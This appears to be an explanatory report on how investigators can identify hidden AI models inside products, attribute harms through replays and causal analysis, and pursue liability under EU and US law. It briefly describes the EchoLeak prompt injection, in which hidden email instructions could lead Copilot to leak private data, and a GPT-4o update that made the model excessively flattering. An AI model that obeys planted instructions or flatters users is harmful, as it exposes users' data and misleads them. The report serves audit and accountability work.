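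Their own tool generates questions that suit the application, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. It sends these questions to the application and a set of candidate models, then compares the answers. It also gives each candidate the first half of the application's answer and checks which continuation is closest to the original. Finally, it sends the application and the candidates the same follow-up question.

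The tool picked the right model out of 27 candidates 80.6% of the time. But the researchers had set up almost all the test applications themselves, using 12 models and 18 sets of instructions. The only live product they tested was a programming chatbot whose maker had already disclosed that it used GPT-4o mini. The tool identified that model correctly, but one success is weak evidence of how it would perform on commercial products. The tool also relies on the same model answering every question, so it could misidentify the model in a product that automatically routes questions to different models.

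Short answers can be enough to identify a model. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) distinguished 25 models with 99.0% accuracy using only ten multiple-choice questions. When they asked 20 times for a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always picked blue, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always picked red. They say a malicious website could use the method on visiting AI agents by disguising the questions as a check for bots. Bruckner identified models from one-word answers to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100".

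A fraud score is hard to trace because the claimant can't choose the question that B sends to C's model and never sees the 0.31 it returns. The score's short length alone would not make it hard to trace. Bruckner, unlike the claimant, could ask the same question many times and see exactly what the model answered.

Sometimes an application reveals which model it uses. According to VentureBeat, a model identifier in intercepted network traffic linked Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5. Such an identifier is usually better evidence than a statistical match, but finding one depends on the developer's carelessness. This method wouldn't help the claimant, whose traffic goes only to the insurer.

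### Testing today for a harm in March

A 200-request audit would require the claimant to submit 200 invented claims, which would look much like fraud. If the insurer cooperated, an investigator could send test claims through its software and read the fraud scores. But those scores also depend on B's formula, and none of these methods was designed for a number that another program has already processed.

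B is in a much better position, because it can send C's service any question it likes. If B had bought access through a reseller, it could compare the reseller's answers with those from C's official service. But when B buys directly from C, the official service is the one being checked, so B has no independent reference.

C may have changed its model several times since the denial in March, so even a perfect match in September would not tell anyone which model scored the claim.

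*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) partly gets around this by using archived web pages. On 20 August 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to models from many providers. Xi compared its published specifications with those of the 422 models in the platform's catalogue, and filtering on two size limits alone left six.

Xi then compared token counts, which the platform reports for every request. If two models split text into tokens the same way, their counts should differ by a constant amount at any prompt length, because the difference comes only from their hidden instructions. Ox Alpha's count was 75 higher than GLM-5.3's on both short and long prompts. Records from 23 August pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and three days later its developer, Zhipu, confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

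Archived pages could also show what C was publishing about its model in March, but not which model answered a particular request. They would not help identify a model that C had never listed publicly. Xi's method allows for this by letting the investigator conclude "cannot attribute" instead of naming the closest match.

The API-TAIL method scores text after a service has returned it, so in principle a tester could also apply it to prompts and replies that B had stored in March. Mei and colleagues did not try this, and they tested replies of up to 30 or 400 tokens, whereas B's are two-decimal numbers. The result would also describe a batch of requests, not an individual one. If C had sent a random 10% of its March requests to a substitute, there would still be a 90% chance that the advertised model had scored the claimant's text.

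B could prepare for future disputes by asking C's service the same obscure questions every day and saving the answers. Fang and colleagues put the cost of one audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $0.67, so a year of daily tests would cost around $245. If C replaced its model, the answers would probably change, and B could date the switch to within a day or so. But a smaller update might change how the model scores insurance claims without changing its answers to those questions.

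## How can investigators decide whether the model caused the harm?

Suppose firm B opens its records, and they show that firm C's model read the claim and returned 0.31. The records establish that a model was involved and, with C's help, which model it was. The most direct way to test whether the model contributed to the harm is to replay the claim. But an investigator also needs to consider what else could have gone wrong, since someone else's mistake may be the only reason the model returned a low number.

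### Other causes of the same denial

Each row of this table is an invented explanation of the denial, with a way to test it.

| Possible cause | How it could lead to the denial | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The insurer's website cuts off the claimant's text after 500 characters | Rerun with the full text |
| Instructions | B's latest instructions tell the model to mark down missing dates | Rerun with the previous instructions |
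| Retrieval | B's software looks up earlier claims to send with the text, and fetches another customer's | Rerun with the right records |
| Filters | A privacy filter deletes names and places, leaving gaps in the story | Rerun with the filter off |
| Threshold | The insurer recently lowered its threshold from 80 to 70 | Compare the score of 74 with the old threshold |
| Ordinary code | B's formula counts the same earlier claim twice | Recalculate the score by hand |
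| Human review | The insurer used to check denials and has stopped | Give the file to reviewers |

In the first four cases, the harm might not have happened without the model's low number, even if the model handled its input reasonably. Whether the model contributed to the harm is therefore a separate question from whether it was defective. In the last three cases, the model could have worked perfectly.

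Human review is the hardest part to test, because the original reviewer remembers the case and can't judge it afresh. The insurer could instead give the file to several other reviewers and show the fraud score to half of them. If those who saw the score denied the claim much more often, the human review was probably not an independent check on the model.

### When two firms' changes combine

These causes can also interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes how components that different firms control can strengthen, weaken or cancel each other's effects. Components can add information to a model's input, change how the model behaves, add details about the user, or remove or reformat content. A provider's safeguards, an integrator's instructions and a user's preferences can all affect the same reply and may conflict.

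The paper gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The software fetches their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an AI service bought from another company classifies the situation as a crisis, and another model writes a reply based on that classification. A moment of stress leads to a formal report, although no component has obviously malfunctioned.

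The paper compares such systems to a blended soup, because it may be impossible to identify the ingredient that made it taste wrong. It argues from examples and earlier research, not experiments, and acknowledges that some components can still be separated. B's formula is separable because it only adds points. The filter, the instructions and the model are harder to separate from one another.

Suppose B turned on its privacy filter in February, the same month that C updated its model. The new version treats gaps in a story as inconsistencies. B could score the claim under all four combinations:

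| | C's January version | C's February version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 0.85, paid | 0.82, paid |
| Filter on | 0.80, paid | 0.31, denied |

Neither B nor C would have found anything wrong if B had tested its filter with the January version and C had tested its update on unfiltered text. Only someone who tested both changes together would have seen the problem. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since seven possible causes, each present or absent, give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so investigators need records to narrow down the possible causes.

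### Which records point to which causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that links possible causes to the records needed to check them. The framework draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

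**System factors** are built into the system and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding (the code that prepares the model's inputs and handles its outputs). In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

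**Contextual factors** are the conditions of a particular use: how clearly someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could get. A customer service agent might give generic advice because it can't access the customer's order history.

**Cognitive errors** are visible failures in one of four steps: observation, understanding, decision-making and action. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand how subscriptions work, choose an insecure card form, or forget to handle errors. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors.

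| Group | Records that help most |
|---|---|
| System factors | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs, code |
| Contextual factors | The user's request, outside information the agent read, the versions, state and errors of its tools |
| Cognitive errors | The model's written reasoning, outputs and actions |

The model's reasoning, outputs and actions can help with all three groups, as can details such as times and identifiers. Investigators need some caution with the written reasoning, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. To reconstruct an incident, they also need access to the system and the same version and settings. Ezell and colleagues want firms to keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions.

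They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. Public information suggested a factor in each of the framework's groups: weak filtering, a malicious email and Copilot's failure to handle the email's instructions properly. But it could not show whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The framework produces hypotheses that investigators still have to test.

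The framework needs some changes to fit a single embedded call rather than an agent. C's training data, B's instructions and B's filter are system factors. The claim text is a contextual factor, and so is the definition of the task, because "consistency" could mean several things. Tools don't apply, since the model doesn't use any.

The only possible cognitive errors are in observation (missing a sentence) and understanding (misreading one), because the model only reads the text and returns a number. The number alone, 0.31, doesn't show which error occurred, and C may not keep or release any written reasoning. B would have to change the sentence and see whether the number changed.

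Investigators need a fourth group for what happens to the output afterwards. An agent may cause harm directly, by sending an email or making a purchase, but C's model can harm the claimant only through B's formula, the insurer's threshold and the lack of human review. The records for this group are the formula, the threshold on the day of the denial and the insurer's procedures.

### Replaying the claim

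B can now test the model's contribution by replaying the claim and changing only the model's part. It keeps the claim text, instructions, filter, formula and claim history as they were in March. Suppose the formula adds 2.3 points for every 0.1 the consistency number is below 1, then rounds the score to a whole number.

| The model's part | Number | Fraud score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February version, unchanged | 0.31 | 74 | Denied |
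| January version | 0.80 | 63 | Paid |
| Neutral value | 0.75 | 64 | Paid |

The unchanged run checks that the replay works. The run with another version tests whether the update mattered, and the run with a neutral value tests whether the model's output for the claim mattered at all. If the January version had returned 0.45, the score would have been 71, and the insurer would have denied the claim under either version. The denial would then have depended on the model's output but not on the update.

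The result depends on which value counts as neutral. B could use the average number for claims that later proved valid, which here is 0.75. Zero would not be neutral, because it would add 23 points, and a blank might trigger one of B's fallbacks. Someone who wanted to clear the model could pick 0.45 and report that the claim would have failed anyway, so investigators should choose the value before they see the results.

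"Everything else" is also easy to get wrong. By September, the claimant's history includes the denied claim from March. If B's software looks up the current history, it will count that claim as a previous claim and may return a higher score.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated environment for testing agents. The researchers saved the environment in 24 states, then restored each one and compared what followed with the original run. Copies restored from the same state always agreed. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in a sequence of random numbers, and the differences disappeared once the researchers restored it.

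Agreement between replays is therefore not enough, because the replays can all be wrong in the same way. The final results also matched in every case, so someone who checked only the results would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who uses a replay as evidence to report how often unchanged replays match the original. B could do this by rerunning a few hundred claims from its March log and comparing the new numbers with the recorded numbers.

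The experiment used a fixed program in place of a model, so it doesn't show how much such errors affect a model's behaviour. But it supports the paper's broader argument for rerunning a case instead of only reading the record, since a reader can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely coincided with it.

### When the output varies

A hosted model can return different outputs for the same input. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that this can happen even at temperature 0, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic. Some recent models don't let customers set a temperature.

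A single rerun can therefore mislead. Suppose B had used a higher temperature, and 100 unchanged replays of the claim produced 62 denials and 38 payments. B would learn very little from one replay in which the January version paid the claim, because the February version also paid it 38% of the time. If 100 replays with the January version produced 20 denials, the update raised the chance of a denial by about 42 percentage points.

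More runs also give a more precise estimate of the denial rate. With 62 denials in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 71%. With three denials in five runs, it is roughly 23% to 88%, which is too wide to be much use.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether AI models can diagnose failures, using unchanged reruns as a control. The researchers gave 13 models the full records of 62 failed runs, in which agents had been doing office work for a simulated online shop. Each model chose one action to replace. The researchers restored the run to that point, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action as a "placebo". The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the placebo's, but there were 5 failures that no model could repair.

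AI models could therefore help investigators come up with explanations to test. But these models saw complete records of a simulation that the researchers could restore exactly. Someone investigating the denied claim would have neither advantage.

### When the old version is gone

C may have withdrawn the February version by the time anyone investigates. B can still run the neutral-value test if it recorded the 0.31, because that test needs only B's formula and the claim history.

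B can no longer test whether the February version would return 0.31 again, or whether different instructions would have changed its answer. If C kept the old model file, it could run these tests itself, but the investigator would have to trust the results. C would also need to recreate the old settings and server software, since a fault in either can change the output even when the model is the same.

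If B had downloaded the model, it could have kept a copy and avoided most of these problems.

### What a staged rollout can reveal

A replay examines one claim. A staged rollout, in which a firm introduces a feature for some cases before others, can show how often the feature makes the difference across many claims. Suppose B adds the consistency check for a random half of its claims. Auditors later examine 1,000 valid claims from each half, and find that the insurer wrongly denied 150 of those scored with the check (15%) and 30 of those scored without it (3%). Then:

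(0.15 − 0.03) / 0.15 = 0.80

Without the check, about 30 in every 1,000 valid claims are wrongly denied. The two groups are comparable, so at most about 30 of the 150 wrong denials in the first group would have happened without it, which leaves at least about 120, or 80%, that happened because of the check.

Statisticians call the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause the *probability of necessity*. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that this calculation gives a lower bound on that probability, here 0.80, when nothing else distorts the comparison. The probability is exactly 0.80 only if the check never prevents a wrong denial. Suppose instead that 20 of the 30 claims that would have failed without the check go through because of it. Then only 10 of the 150 would have failed anyway, and the probability is 140/150, or about 0.93.

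Reading 0.80 as a lower bound depends on several conditions:

- **The groups are comparable.** Random assignment is the best way to ensure this. If B had started with an insurer that already denied more claims, the check would look worse than it was.
- **Auditors look for wrong denials equally hard in both groups.** Counting only successful appeals could distort the comparison if people appeal more often in one group.
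- **One claim's treatment doesn't affect another's.** If the check sent so many claims to human reviewers that they made more mistakes everywhere, the group without it would no longer show what normally happens.
- **The disputed claim resembles those in the rollout.** It must come from the same kind of customer and have gone through the same version of the feature. A silent update halfway through would mix two versions.

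The samples must also be large enough. With 1,000 claims in each group, a 95% confidence interval around the 0.80 runs from about 0.71 to 0.86. The bound still holds if the model's outputs are random. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) proves that the standard bounds are the same for truly random processes.

A feature can even reduce wrong denials overall and still cause most of those that remain. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give a numerical example that fits insurance well. Suppose half of the customers write short descriptions and half write long ones:

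| | Wrong denials with the feature | Wrong denials without it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 short descriptions | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| 500 long descriptions | 50 (10%) | 400 (80%) |
| Total | 250 (25%) | 450 (45%) |

B could truthfully say that its feature had cut wrong denials from 45% to 25%. The overall totals alone would give a lower bound of zero on the share of wrong denials caused by the feature. But among customers who wrote short descriptions, at least 150 of the 200 wrong denials would not have happened without it. That is at least 60% of the 250 wrong denials overall.

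The 0.80 in the first example is an average, so it shouldn't override a reliable replay showing that the insurer would have denied a particular claim anyway. The rollout also tests the whole feature, including B's instructions, filter and formula, so it can't show that C's model was the faulty part.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The fault can also lie in the servers and software that run the model for the integrator. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the company's systems, which made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025 even though the models themselves had not changed.

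The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common. At its peak on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

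The second, a configuration mistake on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or caused obvious errors in code. The third came from new code that triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. As a result, the software sometimes discarded the most likely option when the model was choosing its next word or part of a word. An earlier workaround had masked the bug, but Anthropic removed it, thinking the underlying problem was fixed.

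To a customer, any of these could have looked like a defect in its own product. A developer whose app suddenly produced broken code would naturally check the app first, and knowing the model's name would not have helped. Two products using the same model could also have had very different error rates, depending on how they accessed it. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's.

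Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms, so the reports "didn't point to any single cause", according to Anthropic, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change.

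In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs. Engineers then fixed the routing and reversed the other changes. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the problem there.

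An investigator who replayed the request in October would have reached repaired servers and could have wrongly concluded that the provider had no part in the failure. The best evidence would have been the replies customers had saved and Anthropic's own account, which outsiders could not fully check.

A later case shows the opposite mistake. In early 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the models and the service that ran them were unaffected. The causes were three changes to products built on them:

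- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short.

Anthropic found the effect of that instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and retesting, which is a form of replay. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Finding the bug behind the deleted reasoning took more than a week, even though Anthropic was both the model provider and the integrator and could examine both sides. B and C would each have to ask the other for records, and each would have a reason to suspect the other first.

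### Is there one root cause?

Investigators often look for a *root cause*, an underlying fault that explains everything that followed. Regulators may also expect them to find one. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for large models called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not explained how to do one.

Looking for a single cause gives one firm a definite problem to fix, whereas a long list of contributing factors can let every firm blame the others. Some incidents also fit a single-cause explanation well. For example, Anthropic's configuration mistake put foreign characters into replies, and reversing it solved the problem.

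The compiler fault fits less well. Its cause could be the original bug, the removal of the workaround, or tests too insensitive to detect the problem. Each answer is reasonable and calls for a different repair. Anthropic changed how its software chooses words, worked with the compiler's developers on a fix, and built more sensitive tests.

Responsibility is even harder to assign for the privacy filter and C's February update, because the denial required both. If investigators start with both changes in place and remove either one, the claim goes through, so each change looks entirely responsible. If they start with neither change and add only one, the claim still goes through, so each looks irrelevant.

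Shah deals with this using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It considers the changes in every possible order and, in each order, credits the change that tips the result. The filter and the update each tip the result in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit. In a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong, Shah's software gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about zero. Shah has validated the method only on simulations with known causes.

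A party that gets half of the credit in this sense doesn't necessarily deserve half of the blame. For example, B may have needed the filter to protect its customers' privacy, while C could easily have announced its update.

The best place to prevent a harm may also not be where it began. Canale and Soulis point out that rescuing a failing run need not involve correcting the earliest mistake. For most investigations, identifying that mistake is less useful than listing the changes that would have prevented the harm, who could have made each one, and at what cost. Either B or C could have prevented this denial. The insurer could have too, even without knowing that C existed, by having someone read every claim that scored between 70 and 80 before denying it.

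## What happens in court when the evidence is missing?

A court can order firms to hand over logs, formulas and contracts, but usually only after the claimant has shown some reason to think the case has merit. People harmed by a hidden model may be unable to show this without those same records. The patients suing over TruDi could point to the company's advertising, but the claimant in the insurance example has no similar evidence.

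The claimant may not need to mention AI. If the policy covers burst pipes, the insurer owes the money whatever produced the score, and the claimant can sue for breach of contract. But winning would not reveal the model, and the next person with the same problem would have to start again. The records matter more when someone suffers an injury that no contract covers, or wants to sue a firm they have never dealt with.

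### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly includes software, which lawyers disagreed about under the 1985 directive it replaces.

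A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove that the product contains an AI model or identify the model, although such evidence may help.

The denied claim still falls outside the directive, which covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The claimant lost money, but the pipe ruined the kitchen, not the software. The preamble adds that purely economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

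The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that a firm was at fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have done little for the claimant anyway, because fraud scoring for home insurance is not on the high-risk list and the claimant would still have had to show that the model's output led to the denial.

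Each country also has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts should interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

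### The same software, with an injury

Suppose the insurer also arranges emergency repairs, and in 2027 it buys a new product from firm A to decide who gets a visit first. A customer writes that water is dripping through a light fitting. Firm B uses firm C's model to turn the text into an urgency score. The score falls below the insurer's cut-off, so the software books an electrician for three days later. While waiting, the customer touches a light switch and suffers a severe electric shock.

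Under Article 8, A is liable if its product was defective. It is also liable for damage from defective components within its control, including digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. B's score is such a service, so A is liable for a bad score even if it has never heard of C. B can also be liable, as the maker of the component.

C's position is less clear. A component is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to its integration, and A can hardly have consented to a service it did not know about. A court could avoid this problem by treating B's score as a separate product and C's model as one of that product's components.

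The customer knows only the insurer, which uses the software and so is not its manufacturer unless it puts its own name on the product. The customer could still sue the insurer under national law for negligence or breach of contract. The directive can make liable a distributor that fails to name its supplier within a month of a request, but a firm that uses software does not normally distribute it. So the customer may need the insurer's cooperation, or a national procedure for obtaining evidence before a trial, to learn A's name.

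Once the customer has sued A and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires A to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The customer's message, the three-day delay and the medical records might be enough, because the customer has to make it plausible that the product was defective, not that it contained a hidden model. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require A to present the evidence in an understandable form, so A might have to explain the score as well as supply the log. Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case, so the customer would have to sue C, or rely on national rules, to get C's records.

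If the evidence is still incomplete, Article 10 allows the court to presume some of what the customer would otherwise have to prove:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| A fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
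| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

A can rebut any of these presumptions. But if it refuses to hand over the score, the court will presume a defect. An electric shock is a typical result of misjudging an electrical emergency, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused the shock. The customer could then win without anyone replaying the request.

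If A discloses everything it has but can't explain how B and C produced the score, the customer can rely on the rule in the last row of the table. They would still have to show that a defect or causal link was likely, perhaps with an expert's tests or data from a staged rollout. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make the "excessively difficult" test easier to meet. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

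Under Article 12, the customer can recover the full amount from any liable firm, and the firms can then argue over their shares. The court therefore doesn't have to divide the blame between B's instructions and C's update before the customer gets paid. A also can't reduce what it owes by showing that the insurer should have had someone check the bookings.

Liability is harder to settle when C issues an update without announcing it. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if it came from a software update or connected service within the manufacturer's control. A and the customer could therefore argue about whether A controlled C's update. C has its own defence if the fault lay in the product's design or in the instructions that the product's manufacturer gave C. C might need B's records to use that defence, just as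 the customer needs records from C.

The customer has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable firm. This helps people harmed by hidden components, because the three years do not start while the firm responsible is still unknown. But firms may have deleted their logs long before the customer identifies them, and there is generally a final limit of ten years.

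### What discovery produced in the Workday case

American courts rely on *discovery*, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena outsiders. In practice, the main hurdle is getting a complaint past a motion to dismiss. *Mobley v. Workday* shows how a plaintiff can do this without inside information.

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge dismissed the first complaint but allowed part of an amended one to proceed in July 2024. Mobley had been rejected for more than 100 jobs, sometimes outside business hours and within an hour of applying. The judge found that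 the number and timing of the rejections, together with allegations about biased training data, made it plausible that software was rejecting him automatically.

The judge also had to decide whether applicants could sue Workday, the software vendor. She rejected the theory that it was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent. So, at least at this stage of the case, an integrator can be a defendant even though its customers make the hiring decisions.

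In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court defined their shared injury as losing the chance to compete on equal terms. Applicants therefore do not have to show that they would have got the job, which makes contribution easier to prove. Presence becomes more important, because only people whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened can belong to the group.

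The plaintiffs got some of the evidence they wanted:

| Evidence requested | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers using the HiredScore AI features | Workday had to identify them | Needed to work out who could join |
| Workday's full customer list | Not released to applicants | Could harm Workday's business |
| Bias-testing data | Withheld | Lawyer-client privilege |
| Customers' data on applicants | Workday did not have to produce it | Workday had no right to obtain it on demand |
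| Workday's own workforce and compliance documents | Workday had to produce them | It uses the same AI tools itself |

Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) dates the HiredScore order to 29 July 2025. The following month, as HR Dive reported, the judge had Workday give an outside administrator the list of employers that had turned on AI features, so that the administrator could check whether applicants were eligible. This is a sensible way to establish where an AI component was present without publishing a firm's customer list.

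The last three decisions in the table date from 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* adds that some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to get the applicant data from Workday. The plaintiffs could have been sent back and forth between the customers and the vendor, and the court encouraged the parties to work out a solution. Some evidence may never have existed. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a discovery order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership data for the evaluation data used to check its models for bias.

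On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued there was "no evidence" that its AI features had scored the overwhelming majority of them. Workday also opposed broader classes based on race, sex, age and disability. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

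Workday's strongest point is that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had turned on one of the disputed features. Its point that applicants reported rejection or silence from employers both with and without the features turned on is less convincing. Most job applications fail, so both groups would contain plenty of rejections even if the features made them more common. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates for similar applicants at each kind of employer, and the employers hold much of that data.

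### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case can get the records more easily because the insurer and the model's developer belong to the same corporate group. They also knew the model's name. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) credits the news outlet STAT with exposing the algorithm in November 2023, the month the lawsuit began.

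The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used a program called nH Predict to deny post-hospital care to people with Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) explains that the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept those based on the insurer's own coverage terms. The plaintiffs say those terms promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. If so, the plaintiffs could prove a breach by showing that the model made those decisions instead, without having to show that it had a technical fault.

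On 9 March 2026, the court granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests at least in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) says the plaintiffs can now examine, among other things, how the algorithm works, who designed it, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The judge gave the companies an extra month, until 29 April, to produce tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

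The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth wrongly denied anyone care. In August the two sides were still arguing over a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add more than a year after the deadline, as *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows.

The denied home insurance claim would be more like Workday's case than UnitedHealth's. A, B and C are separate companies, so a court order against the insurer would get the claimant the score but not B's formula. The claimant would have to subpoena each firm in turn, and each could object that the records were privileged, secret or held elsewhere.

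### What contracts decide

Contracts between these firms settle many questions that a court would otherwise have to decide. They can require one firm to cover another's losses, cap what a supplier owes, and determine who can see which logs. But under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what an injured person recovers.

Suppose a court awards €200,000 to the customer who got the electric shock, and A pays it all. A blames B's score, but their contract limits B's liability to €20,000. If the cap is valid under national law, A must bear the other €180,000. A could also try to recover money from C, but only if it knows C exists and can show that C's model was defective, which would probably require C's records.

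Article 12 has an exception for small software firms. A cannot recover anything from B if B was a small enterprise when it put its component on the market and A had agreed in the contract not to pursue B. This protects start-ups from ruinous claims, but also gives A a reason to check the component it is buying.

Access to evidence can depend on a single contract clause. Workday's standard agreement allowed Workday to release customers' data under a court order, but the judge found that this did not give it the right to demand the data. In the repair example, A could require B to keep its scoring records, name its model provider and pass on notices of updates. B would need matching promises from C. Reed Smith advises firms to check that their contracts give them the information they would need to defend themselves.

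### Do presumptions encourage better records?

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* argues that the directive's disclosure rules shift some of the investigative work onto those best placed to do it. The presumptions should strengthen that effect. A has a chance of rebutting the presumptions if it can show what text it sent, what score came back and why the score was reasonable. Reed Smith is already telling clients to find out where they keep records of testing and updates, and how quickly they could explain them. No court has yet applied the new rules, so it is unknown whether firms will keep better records.

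The directive punishes hiding a log more clearly than not keeping one, which weakens the incentive to keep logs. The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a firm that never recorded the score could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The customer could respond that the firm broke a mandatory safety rule by not keeping the log, or that the log's absence made proof excessively difficult, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

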